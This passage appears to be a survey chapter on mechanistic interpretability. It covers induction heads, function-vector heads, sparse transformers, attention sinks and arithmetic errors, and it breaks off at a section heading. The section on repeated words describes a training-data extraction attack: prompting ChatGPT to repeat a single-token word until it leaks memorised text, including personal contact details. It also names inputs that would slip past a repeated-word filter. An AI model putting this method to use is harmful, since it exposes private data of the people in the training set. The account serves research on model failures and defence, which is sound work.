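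In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use what heads in the first layer have added to the residual stream. The model that the group analysed used this almost entirely to complete the pattern [A][B]…[A] with [B]. First, a *previous-token head* in the first layer attends from each position to the one before and adds information about the token there. An *induction head* in the second layer then compares the current token with this information. Its attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is roughly

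$$s_{ij} \approx t_i^\top W\, t_{j-1},$$

where $t_i$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$. The matrix $W$ combines weights from both heads and gives matching tokens a high score. Because the key at position $j$ describes the token at $j-1$, the head attends to the token *after* the earlier copy. Finally, it raises the logit of the token it finds there.

The table shows these steps for the text "The Dursleys knew. The Durs", where the tokens of the name are "D", "urs" and "leys".

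| Position | Token | Information from the previous-token head | Induction head attends to | Token it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | – | start of text | – |
| 2 | D | after "The" | start of text | – |
| 3 | urs | after "D" | start of text | – |
| 4 | leys | after "urs" | start of text | – |
| 5 | knew | after "leys" | start of text | – |
| 6 | . | after "knew" | start of text | – |
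| 7 | The | after "." | position 2 | D |
| 8 | D | after "The" | position 3 | urs |
| 9 | urs | after "D" | position 4 | leys |

At position 9, the current token "urs" matches the note "after 'urs'" at position 4, so the head copies "leys". When there is no match, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The heads still attended to the right places, although ordinary knowledge of which words go together was useless. The group also checked the weights. If the account is right, both $W$ and the matrix that produces the head's output should map tokens to themselves and so have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads scored extremely high on this measure for both matrices. The group had selected these heads for taking a lot of information from the previous-token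 head, which did not guarantee this result.

### The claim about larger models

A few months later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They defined in-context learning as a model's use of earlier text to predict later text, and measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. They could not analyse the weights of large models in as much detail as those of small ones, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour. When a sequence of random tokens repeats, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time and increase that token's predicted probability.

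The group followed 34 models through training, the largest with about 13 billion weights. Between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that a model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss showed a bump then too. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and gained little from the longer context.

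Individual predictions changed as expected. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, a model became much better at predicting "leys" in "The Dursleys", a name that had appeared before. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The shared timing could still have another cause. Models may learn at this stage to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other mechanisms. To test the connection more directly, the group let each head mix the key at a position with the key before it:

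$$k'_j = \sigma k_j + (1-\sigma)\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. This does the job of the previous-token head, so one layer is enough for an induction head. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives its best evidence, from ablation, only for small models. In those without MLPs, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, removing the heads also reduced in-context learning, but the researchers did not consider this proof that the heads were the main cause. They did not ablate heads in their full-scale models, and rated the evidence there as correlational.

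The large models contained induction heads that did more than copy. One matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another, given a made-up classification task, placed about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier examples of the right category. These cases make the broader claim plausible, but a few examples cannot show how much of in-context learning such heads explain. The mechanism can also vary. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the group saw signs of induction heads that find the position of the earlier copy and move one step forward.

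### Few-shot learning depends on other heads

Most researchers use "in-context learning" for something narrower, namely learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, or few-shot learning. In 2023, two groups found another mechanism for this. Some attention heads produce a *function vector*, a compact representation of the task. To find these heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming the opposite of a word. They then insert this average, $\bar a$, into a prompt whose example answers they have shuffled. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer $y$:

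$$S(a) = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt}).$$

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They took the top 2 per cent of heads on each score. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the others. But the scores were correlated, as function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads.

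This correlation had made earlier ablation studies misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks fell by more than when they removed random heads. But when they repeated the test and spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random ones in models with more than a billion weights. In the reverse test, removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably, and the gap widened with model size. The two kinds of head had similar effects in the smallest model, so studying only models of that size would have led to wrong conclusions about larger ones.

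The test cannot show which ability matters in a head that both copies and carries a function vector, because such a head stays in place when the researchers spare function-vector heads.

The results were different for the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models with at least 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did. In the smallest models, neither removal had a clear effect.

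Much of the original claim therefore still holds. Induction heads exist in models of many sizes and help them use earlier text. But the evidence no longer supports treating these heads as the main cause of few-shot learning in large models. It also remains unproven that they account for most of the difference in loss in those models, since their advantage on that measure shrank as models grew.

Induction heads may also matter for few-shot learning indirectly. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that they help models learn function-vector heads, which are more complex. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but none changed from function-vector heads into induction heads. However, some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. Testing the suggestion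 would require preventing induction heads from forming during training.

### A language model built to be read

Another strategy is to train a small language model so that its circuits are easy to read. In ordinary models, superposition may spread one feature over many neurons, and each neuron connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which almost all weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

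The models learned to predict Python code. The group tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, the group removed as many nodes as it could while keeping the loss low. A node is a neuron, an attention channel or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The group removed a node by fixing it at its average value over the training data. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

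One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections:

1. The embedding of the opening token adds a signal to the residual stream that depends on the kind of quotation mark.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP read this signal. One is a detector, which is positive for both kinds. The other is a classifier, positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
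3. At the last token of the string, an attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value.
4. A positive output from this head makes a closing double mark more likely, and a negative output makes a single mark more likely.

With $d_j$ for the detector and $c_j$ for the classifier at position $j$, the head computes

$$\text{output} = \sum_j a_j c_j, \qquad a_j = \text{softmax}_j(q\,d_j).$$

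The query $q$ is a positive constant, so nearly all the attention goes to the opening mark, however many words come in between. The output is therefore close to the value of $c_j$ at that mark. This circuit performs the task almost perfectly with all other nodes fixed at their averages, and the model fails without it. But its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the explanation covers only the nine that this task needs.

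A second circuit, which decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, let the group predict the model's errors. One attention head averages a signal that is high at opening brackets, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. If the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, $k$ opening brackets among $n$ tokens give an average of $k/n$. In 10 tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2 and a flat list with one averages 0.1. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the model should mistake it for a flat list.

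The complete model did make this mistake on long lists. It also closed a flat list with two brackets when the group put extra opening brackets in a preceding comment. Ordinary models of similar ability also made errors on long lists, so the sparse model had helped find an error in models not designed to be readable. This suggests that ordinary models count brackets in a similar way, but long lists might also be harder for other reasons.

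A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, resembles an induction head. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type, and a later head uses the name to find that place.

### The price of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. In a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger without adding nonzero weights improves both, but the group could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. According to Barez and colleagues, this was still a challenge in November 2026.

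A circuit can also be readable but wrong. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), a researcher in Anthropic's fellows programme repeated the work on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits. But the pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. This circuit reached over 95 per cent accuracy with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Since the model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts with other uses.

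In another test, the model had to choose a pronoun that matched the first of two names. The researcher pruned it only on prompts with one male and one female name, where choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name also works. Many of the resulting circuits failed when both names had the same gender, although the complete model got 81 per cent of those prompts right, so these circuits had left out the method that the model used.

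The researcher mostly set removed nodes to zero rather than to their average value, which gives smaller circuits but may make them less faithful. The criticism also concerns the pruning, so sparse training may still be useful. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of individual nonzero weights have an understandable role, far more than in ordinary models. The bracket circuit is less open to this objection because the group confirmed its predictions in the unpruned model.

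### Linking sparse models to ordinary ones

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests two ways to address the inefficiency of training sparse models, which are developing more efficient training methods and extracting sparse circuits from existing models. For the second, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate between its activations and those of an ordinary model before every attention and MLP step. They also ran hybrids that switched from one model to the other partway through, and trained the sparse model to bring the hybrids' output close to that of the ordinary model alone.

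The group tested the link by changing one channel in the sparse model and translating the change into the ordinary one. For strings that opened with a double quotation mark, they shifted the channel for quotation mark type towards "single". The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

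These results are preliminary because they cover two tasks in a four-layer model. They show that the translated directions influence the ordinary model, but not that that model computes those features with the same circuit.

### What independently trained models share

A small model could also be a good stand-in if it shared something more abstract than heads or circuits with a large one. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for the smallest part of the activation space that a model needs for a task. The method starts with two matrices. $H$ contains the activations for many inputs, and $J$ describes how strongly the relevant outputs respond to a small change in each activation. A singular value decomposition,

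$$HJ^\top = U\Sigma V^\top,$$

ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them and how much this affects the output. The top few directions form the candidate *algorithmic core*. Schiffman then checks whether the model can do the task with only the core and whether it fails without it.

| Task | Models | Dimensions of the core | What the models share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a random sequence of four symbols | 3 one-layer transformers | 3 of 64 | The dynamics of the sequence |
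| Addition modulo 53 | 3 two-layer transformers | About 15 soon after grokking | Rotation, at different frequencies |
| Matching a verb to a singular or plural subject | 6 language models | 1 | An axis for grammatical number |
| Working out who receives something | 6 language models | 6 to 51, at two positions | A similar mapping between the positions |

In the first task, the next symbol depends only on the current one, according to a fixed table of probabilities. The three networks had almost unrelated weights, and their cores lay in nearly perpendicular directions. But the contents of the cores correlated at about 0.99 after allowing for their different coordinates. The cores also reproduced the table's eigenvalues, which describe how the sequence evolves.

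For modular addition, the method found rotation without Schiffman specifying it in advance. The cores stayed compact without weight decay, but with continued weight decay they grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions, as the networks spread the same calculation over nearly all 26 possible frequencies. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, so it favours many small contributions over a few large ones.

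The six language models were Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and three versions of GPT-2, with 124 million to 32 billion weights. In each, a single axis in the later layers controlled whether the model preferred "are" and "were" or "is" and "was". For the prompt "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the axis reduced the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. When Schiffman adjusted the axis throughout a longer text, GPT-2 Medium wrote that "all men is created equal". Other verbs changed too, so the axis seems to represent grammatical number in general.

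Positions along this axis correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families. Some correlation is unavoidable because all six models usually choose the right verb. The correlations remained positive after Schiffman controlled for whether the subject and the distracting noun were singular or plural, which is better evidence that the models share more than correct answers.

The last task is harder, because the model has to notice that John appears twice in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and answer "Mary". A core at the final token could reverse the answer, but removing it left the behaviour largely intact. Disrupting the task required removing cores at both the repeated name and the final token, with 16 to 143 dimensions in total. When Schiffman altered the core at the repeated name, a linear map fitted in each model predicted, on average, 77 per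 cent of the change in the core at the final token. A map from another model, after translation between the models' coordinates, still predicted 60 per cent.

The method requires a precise task chosen in advance. It locates the relevant information in a model but does not identify the heads and neurons that put it there. Someone who finds the number axis in GPT-2 Small can therefore expect a similar one in Qwen2.5, but would have to search again for the components that compute it.

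## Language models that fail to keep repeating a word

In July 2023, researchers discovered that ChatGPT could not keep repeating a single word. When they asked it to repeat "poem" forever, it did so several hundred times and then switched to unrelated text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reported that this text was often nonsense, but that a small part of it matched the model's training data word for word. For 200 dollars in fees, the researchers extracted more than 10,000 such passages, some containing people's contact details.

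The failure occurred only with words that are a single token. Nasr and colleagues measured this in a related OpenAI model whose output probabilities are available. After about 250 repeats of a one-token word, the probability of another repeat fell from 90 per cent to below 0.1 per cent. With words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99 per cent even after several thousand repeats, so the length of the output alone cannot be the cause.

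The group could only guess at the reason. During training, developers join many documents into one sequence and put a special token at each boundary, and the model learns to ignore everything before that token. A long repetition might have a similar effect, making the model continue as if a new document had started. ChatGPT's weights are secret, but the group found some support for this guess in Llama 7B, which also fails to keep repeating a word. In its last layer, the query vectors at the repeated tokens became more and more similar to the query vector at the start-of-text token.

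### Repeated words attract attention

In 2025, Yona and colleagues traced the failure to attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. Induction heads, for example, attend to the start of the text when there is no earlier copy of the current token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that in many models, the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Attending to the first token therefore changes little in these models.

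Models come to depend on their attention sinks. Researchers at the MIT HAN Lab found that language models produced gibberish in long conversations after the oldest tokens were deleted to save memory. Keeping just the first four of these allowed the models to process more than four million tokens.

Yona's group worked mainly with Llama 2 7B. When they gave the model the word "the" repeated many times, the repeated tokens received about as much attention in the middle layers as the first token of an ordinary sentence does.

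The group then compared the tokens' vectors in the residual stream. Early in the model, the first token's vector becomes far longer than those of ordinary tokens. The vectors of repeated words also grew longer as the repetition continued, until they were about as long as the first token's.

The model rescales every vector before each layer, so length alone does not attract attention. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, a few coordinates account for nearly all of the extra length, so the rescaled vector is almost the same whatever the word was. Attention heads can therefore learn queries that match it.

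### The sink neurons

To find out where the long vectors come from, Yona and colleagues ranked neurons by how much they added to the first token's vector. In Llama 2, they identified two "sink neurons" in the second layer. When they set the output of these neurons to zero, the long vectors shrank sharply, both at the first token and at the repeated ones. They had chosen the neurons for their effect on the first token, so only the effect on the repeated tokens was unexpected, and it is good evidence that the long vectors in both places have the same cause.

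Sun and colleagues located the growth in the same layer of Llama 2 and worked out how it happens. For the few tokens affected, the MLP's output in each of the large coordinates is approximately

$$\lambda\,(s^\top h)^2,$$

where $h$ is the token's rescaled vector, $s$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda$ is a very large number. Because of the square, a vector that points along $s$ produces an enormous output, while most others produce little. The large coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they all grow together. Near the end of the model, other MLPs add similar values with the opposite sign, which brings the vector back to a normal length before the model makes its prediction.

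### How the model recognises the first token

Llama 2 must distinguish the first token before it reaches the sink neurons. The model encodes position only by rotating queries and keys, which gives an attention head the distance between two tokens, and it adds no position label to the token vectors. But a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token is the only one that must put all its attention on itself.

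Yona and colleagues found that the first attention layer uses this restriction. A token's own query and key are nearly at right angles there, so the heads tend to attend to other tokens. An ordinary token therefore receives a mixture of values from the tokens before it, while the first token receives only its own value. This difference is enough to separate the two kinds of token completely, and the group found a single neuron in the first MLP that does so.

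The layer thus detects a token that has no others to attend to, which in ordinary text is only the first token. In a long run of one word, each token has many others to attend to, but they all have the same value, so their average is also that value. The result is almost the same as for a token on its own, and the sink neurons respond to it too.

### Why a long run resembles a single token

Suppose a prompt consists of $k$ fixed tokens, such as the instruction to repeat a word, followed by $n$ copies of one token. Yona's group proved that as $n$ grows, the vector at the last copy approaches the vector that the token would have if it were the entire prompt.

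Consider a single head in the first layer. If $v$ is the value of the repeated token, and $v_j$ and $a_j$ are the value and the attention share of the $j$-th prefix token, the head's output at the last copy is

$$\sum_{j\le k} a_j v_j + \Big(1-\sum_{j\le k} a_j\Big)v.$$

For a token on its own, the output would be just $v$. The two differ only because of the prefix, whose share of attention shrinks as the run gets longer. The scores that enter the softmax are bounded, so no token can receive a share of more than $e^\delta/n$, where $\delta$ is a constant that depends on the model's weights. If no value vector is longer than $r$, the difference is therefore at most

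$$\frac{2rk\,e^\delta}{n},$$

which goes to zero as $n$ grows.

Suppose the prefix has 10 tokens and the head gives each of them 20 times as much attention as it gives one copy of the repeated word. With $n$ copies of the word, the prefix receives $200/(200+n)$ of the attention. If the prefix tokens have the value 0 and the repeated word has the value 1, a single copy of the word with no prefix would give an output of 1.

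| Copies of the word | Prefix's share of attention | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 200 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 17% | 0.83 |
| 4,000 | 5% | 0.95 |

The proof extends this to deeper layers on the grounds that each layer turns similar inputs into similar outputs. This step is a little too brief, because deeper layers also attend to the earliest copies, whose vectors still differ considerably from a lone token's. But the share of attention on those copies also shrinks as more copies are added. If the error at the $m$-th copy is proportional to $1/m$, the average error over $n$ copies is roughly proportional to $(\ln n)/n$, which goes to zero.

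The theorem makes the earlier guess about a new document more precise. As the word is repeated more times, the model's prediction approaches the one it would make after seeing the word once, with no instruction before it. The theorem also helps explain why longer words don't cause this failure. When a word has two tokens, the heads average two different values, and the average generally matches neither.

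The theorem does not give the number of copies needed, so Yona and colleagues measured the output of Llama 2's first attention layer during runs of up to 500 copies. The output moved close to that for a lone token.

### Tests in other models

The group also found sink neurons in three other models, where ablating them likewise shortened the vectors of both first and repeated tokens. The number of repeats needed to produce a false sink varied widely.

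| Model | Repeats needed | Layer with sink neurons | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 | Third | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | Second | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,200 | Second | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,000 | Second | 2 |

The explanation also led to a new prediction. For many tokens in Llama 2, a single head in the first layer is enough to separate first from later tokens, but which head does so depends on the token. Tokens therefore fall into groups, and each head attends to tokens outside its own group. If this is right, a sequence of different words from one group should also produce false sinks, because the head has nothing to attend to. The researchers tested such sequences and found vectors far longer than those of ordinary tokens, which confirms the prediction about sinks. A filter that only checks for repeated words would miss these inputs. The researchers did not measure how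 often such sequences make the model drift or reveal training data. They found this behaviour of the first attention layer only in Llama 2, so the other models may recognise the first token differently.

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) later tested the central idea more directly in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*. They took ordinary text and forced the 16th token to attend only to itself, as the first token has to. If this creates a sink, the 16th token should become one. They measured the share of a model's attention heads that gave the token more than 30 per cent of their attention on average. That share rose from under 1 per cent to 84 per cent in Llama 2 7B and from almost zero to between 47 and 74 per cent in three other models, but only from 4 to 15 per cent in a newer version of Mistral 7B. Restricting the token in this way in just the first three layers had at least 90 per cent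 of the full effect, which fits with the early layers that Yona's group had identified.

Kiya and colleagues also gave the models runs of one repeated token with nothing before them. In Llama 3.2 3B, the extreme values appeared at every position. When the researchers inserted a single different token, the extreme values appeared only before it. Llama 2 and Qwen2 behaved similarly, but the effect was weaker and less consistent in Mistral and Pythia. The mechanism is therefore well supported for the Llama models but probably does not fully explain Mistral's behavior.

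### A correction to one neuron

If the sink neurons cause the failure, keeping their activations low at repeated tokens should prevent it. Yona and colleagues changed one sink neuron and nothing else in the model. The second token of a prompt is normally not a sink, so they copied the neuron's activation there to every later token in the prompt, and held it at that value while the model wrote its answer. They left the neuron's activation at the first token unchanged, so that token remained a sink.

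With this correction, Llama 1 kept repeating the word in the group's published examples. The group also ran three models on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Llama 2's scores changed by between −0.2 and +1.0 percentage points. Llama 1's largest change was a loss of 1.8 points, on a test of truthfulness. Mistral lost between 0.5 and 1.1 points on each of the five tests.

Changing one neuron can stop the drift, which is the best evidence that false sinks cause it rather than just accompany it. However, the group reported only examples, with no success rate. The repair was unusually simple; for some other failures, researchers have found the cause but no good fix.

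### What attention sinks are for

The failure showed how Llama 2 creates a sink, but not why training produces one. The simplest view is that a sink is a place to put unused attention. Kiya and colleagues describe a more specific proposal from 2025, the *anti-overmixing theory*. Every attention layer mixes information from different positions, so after many layers the tokens' vectors could become too similar to be useful. A head that attends to the first token adds almost nothing, which slows the mixing. This theory complements the simpler view by explaining why a model would benefit from heads that do nothing.

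*Attention Sinks* (2025) gives sinks a more active role, which it calls "catch, tag, release". A sink catches the attention of a group of tokens, and its value adds the same direction to all their vectors as a tag. Later layers can use the tag to find the group again. In one head with two sinks, the outputs clustered by which sink each token had attended to, and the same clusters appeared in the residual stream of deeper layers. Probes could read information from the tags, such as whether a statement was true, though the model may not use it. The account is mainly about sinks that appear later in a text, for example at punctuation marks, so it may be right about those even if the first token mostly collects unused attention.

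It is also unclear how much a model needs its sinks. By changing the design of language models before training, Sun and colleagues could remove the extreme values while the sinks remained, and could suppress either one without making the models worse at predicting text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) likewise found that a gate on attention halved the largest values but left about as much attention on the first token. The long vectors that Yona's group found are therefore one way of producing a sink, and training can produce sinks in other ways. Removing the sink breaks a model that has learned to rely on it, though a model with a different design may not need one. According to the MIT HAN Lab, OpenAI has built a sink mechanism into its open-weight gpt-oss models.

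### A different mechanism in GPT-2

GPT-2 makes a useful comparison because it adds a learned position vector to every token. The first token is therefore labelled as the first from the start, and the model has no need to detect a token on its own. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied the smallest version of the model, which has 124 million weights. They found that the MLP in the first layer turns the position vector of the first token into extreme values in three coordinates. Each query in GPT-2 also contains a fixed part $b$, which does not depend on the current token. For a key $k_j$, it adds

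$$b^\top k_j$$

to the attention score from every later position. This term is especially large for the first token, because the weights that produce its key respond strongly to the three extreme coordinates.

Ran-Milo and colleagues then changed one part of the model at a time and measured how much attention the first position received from tokens in the second half of a text.

| Change | Attention to the first position |
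|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Remove the first token's word embedding | 56.1% |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 1.7% |
| Set the fixed part of all queries to zero | 25.1% |
| Cut the key weights for the three extreme coordinates | 36.7% |
| Cut the key weights for three random coordinates | 56.3% |

The sink clearly depends on the position vector, not on the word. The comparison with random coordinates also shows that the three extreme coordinates have a specific role. No single part of this mechanism is essential to sinks in general, since other models have sinks without fixed query terms, without MLPs or without any position encoding.

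GPT-2 should also be less prone to confusing repeated words with the first token. The theorem covers only position encodings that act on queries and keys, as in Llama. In GPT-2, the position vectors also affect the values, so identical words have different values at different positions. Dial (2025) did not notice the confusion in GPT-2, but had not specifically looked for it. In *The curious case of the BOS token*, Dial had earlier traced one of the extreme coordinates to an early MLP. Researchers have reproduced the sink in GPT-2, but the absence of the failure remains a prediction.

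### What remains unexplained

The explanation comes from studying models with public weights. ChatGPT fails in a similar way, plausibly through the same mechanism, but researchers outside OpenAI cannot check its neurons. Even in Llama 2, Yona and colleagues found that some words, such as "dust" and "bit", did not produce sinks in their runs. The theorem applies to every word, but it describes only what happens after enough repetitions, so these runs may have been too short.

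Other errors with repeated words may have different causes. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) examined five Llama and Qwen models that miscount identical words in a list. The models spread their attention over the list to nearly the same degree in a condition where they failed and in one where they succeeded. The start-of-text token also received the most attention in both conditions, so attention sinks do not explain the miscounting.

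The biggest gap concerns the text a model produces once it drifts. In one example from Yona's group, Llama 1 went from repeating "company" to advertising copy about a company, as the theorem would suggest for a model that starts afresh from that word. But after repeating "poem" it wrote repetitively about the nineteenth century, and Pythia 12B went from repeating "as" to a description of 3D printing that closely resembled a web page in its training data.

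The theorem also does not explain why some drifting models reproduce their training data. Nasr and colleagues found that Llama 7B drifted without doing so. Asking ChatGPT to repeat "company" led to memorised text 164 times as often as asking it to repeat "know", although both are single tokens. This is partly because some words make the model drift less often, but even when it drifts, some words lead to less memorised text than others. Yona and colleagues leave open how a false sink leads to leaked training data.

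## Wrong digits in long addition

Adding two long numbers means repeating one simple rule for each column, yet language models often get a digit wrong. To study these errors, some researchers sorted the wrong answers of large models and looked for the cause inside a model, while others trained small transformers only to add.

Unlike modular addition, ordinary addition involves carrying. When a column comes to 10 or more, a 1 moves to the next column on the left. People start with the units, so they know each carry by the time they need it. A language model that writes only the answer has to start with the leftmost digit, which may depend on every column to its right. For example, 4,445 + 5,554 is 9,999, but changing 5,554 to 5,555 makes the sum 10,000, which changes every digit of the answer.

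### Shifted numbers and close carries

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to add two random numbers and write only the answer. They tested numbers of 1 to 100 digits, with 100 sums for each length. Every model became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, but it sometimes failed to use code or miscopied the result.

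Two mistakes accounted for most of the wrong answers. The first is misalignment, in which the model shifts one of the numbers sideways before adding. For 555,555 + 123,456, shifting the first number by one place gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. The group counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched the sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002 per cent of the time.

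The other mistake is a close carry error. The model carries a 1 from a column that totals 9, or fails to carry from one that totals 10. The total includes any carry from the right. In 11 + 19 = 30, the units total 10, so an answer that starts with 2 is a close carry error.

| Model | Errors that the two mistakes explain | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Up to 3 |
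| GPT-4o | 77.5% | Up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 |

Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Some of the remaining errors were runaway answers, which were at least 50 per cent too long and sometimes had thousands of digits.

The close carry errors are selective. Columns that total 10 and columns that total 15 both need a carry, but the models failed far more often at 10. They can evidently carry, and go wrong mainly when the total is near the threshold for carrying.

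### The effect of three-digit tokens

GPT-5's accuracy was higher whenever the number of digits was a multiple of three, particularly for longer numbers, so it did not fall steadily with length. Bie and colleagues attribute this to how GPT-5 splits numbers into tokens, taking three digits at a time from the left. For example, 123456789 becomes 123, 456 and 789, but 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. GPT-5 makes more mistakes when the last token is short.

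To check the other models, the group applied a Fourier transform to their misalignment rates to look for patterns that repeat as the numbers get longer. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 had a clear peak at a period of three. The three models that read each digit as a separate token had none. Anthropic's token counter goes up by one for every three digits, which indicates that Claude also groups digits in threes. When Claude and GPT-4o misaligned two numbers, they most often shifted one of them by three places, the length of a full token, while the Gemini and Gemma models usually shifted it by one.

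This is good evidence that tokens influence where models misalign numbers, though the models also differ in many other ways. Singh and Strouse found more direct evidence in 2024, when they showed that GPT-4 added more accurately if separators forced it to group digits from the right. But the models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall than those with three-digit tokens, so longer tokens may help as long as they all have the same length.

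### One chance to fail per close carry

For close carries, Bie and colleagues propose a very simple model. Each close carry goes wrong with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. A sum with $n$ close carries then has no carry error with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so adding two 75-digit numbers involves about 15 of them. The model gets all 15 right 74 per cent of the time if $p$ is 2 per cent, but only 46 per cent of the time if $p$ is 5 per cent.

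The formula alone would be hard to refute because $p$ can be chosen to fit, so the group also tested where the first error occurs. If the errors are independent, a model should handle exactly $i$ close carries correctly before its first error with probability $p(1-p)^i$. On sums with 15 close carries, this prediction matched the results closely for several models, and best for Gemma 3 27B. Some models were less likely to fail at the last close carry than predicted.

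On this account, long sums fail because they contain more risky columns, not because the model becomes less accurate as it works through the sum. The account does not explain why some close carries go wrong and others do not.

### Tests of newer models

Newer models do much better when they have enough tokens to reason. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested several on 31 October 2026, with 20 sums for each length. The three strongest ran at high reasoning settings and could use up to 32,768 tokens per answer.

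| Model | 10, 30 and 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 of 60 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The comparison with the earlier models is imperfect because Bie's group asked for only the answer. The samples are also small. A model that fails on one 100-digit sum in 20 would still get 20 out of 20 about a third of the time. But the best models no longer have obvious trouble at the lengths where the 2025 models struggled. Weaker models still fail at those lengths. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b got only half of the 100-digit sums right, mostly because it ran out of tokens.

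Most of Gemini's errors were also unfinished answers. The wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were complete and looked just like right ones. They differed from the correct sum in 1 to 637 digits. Mohsenvand did not sort them by type, so it is unclear whether close carries and misalignment are still the main causes.

### A carry potential

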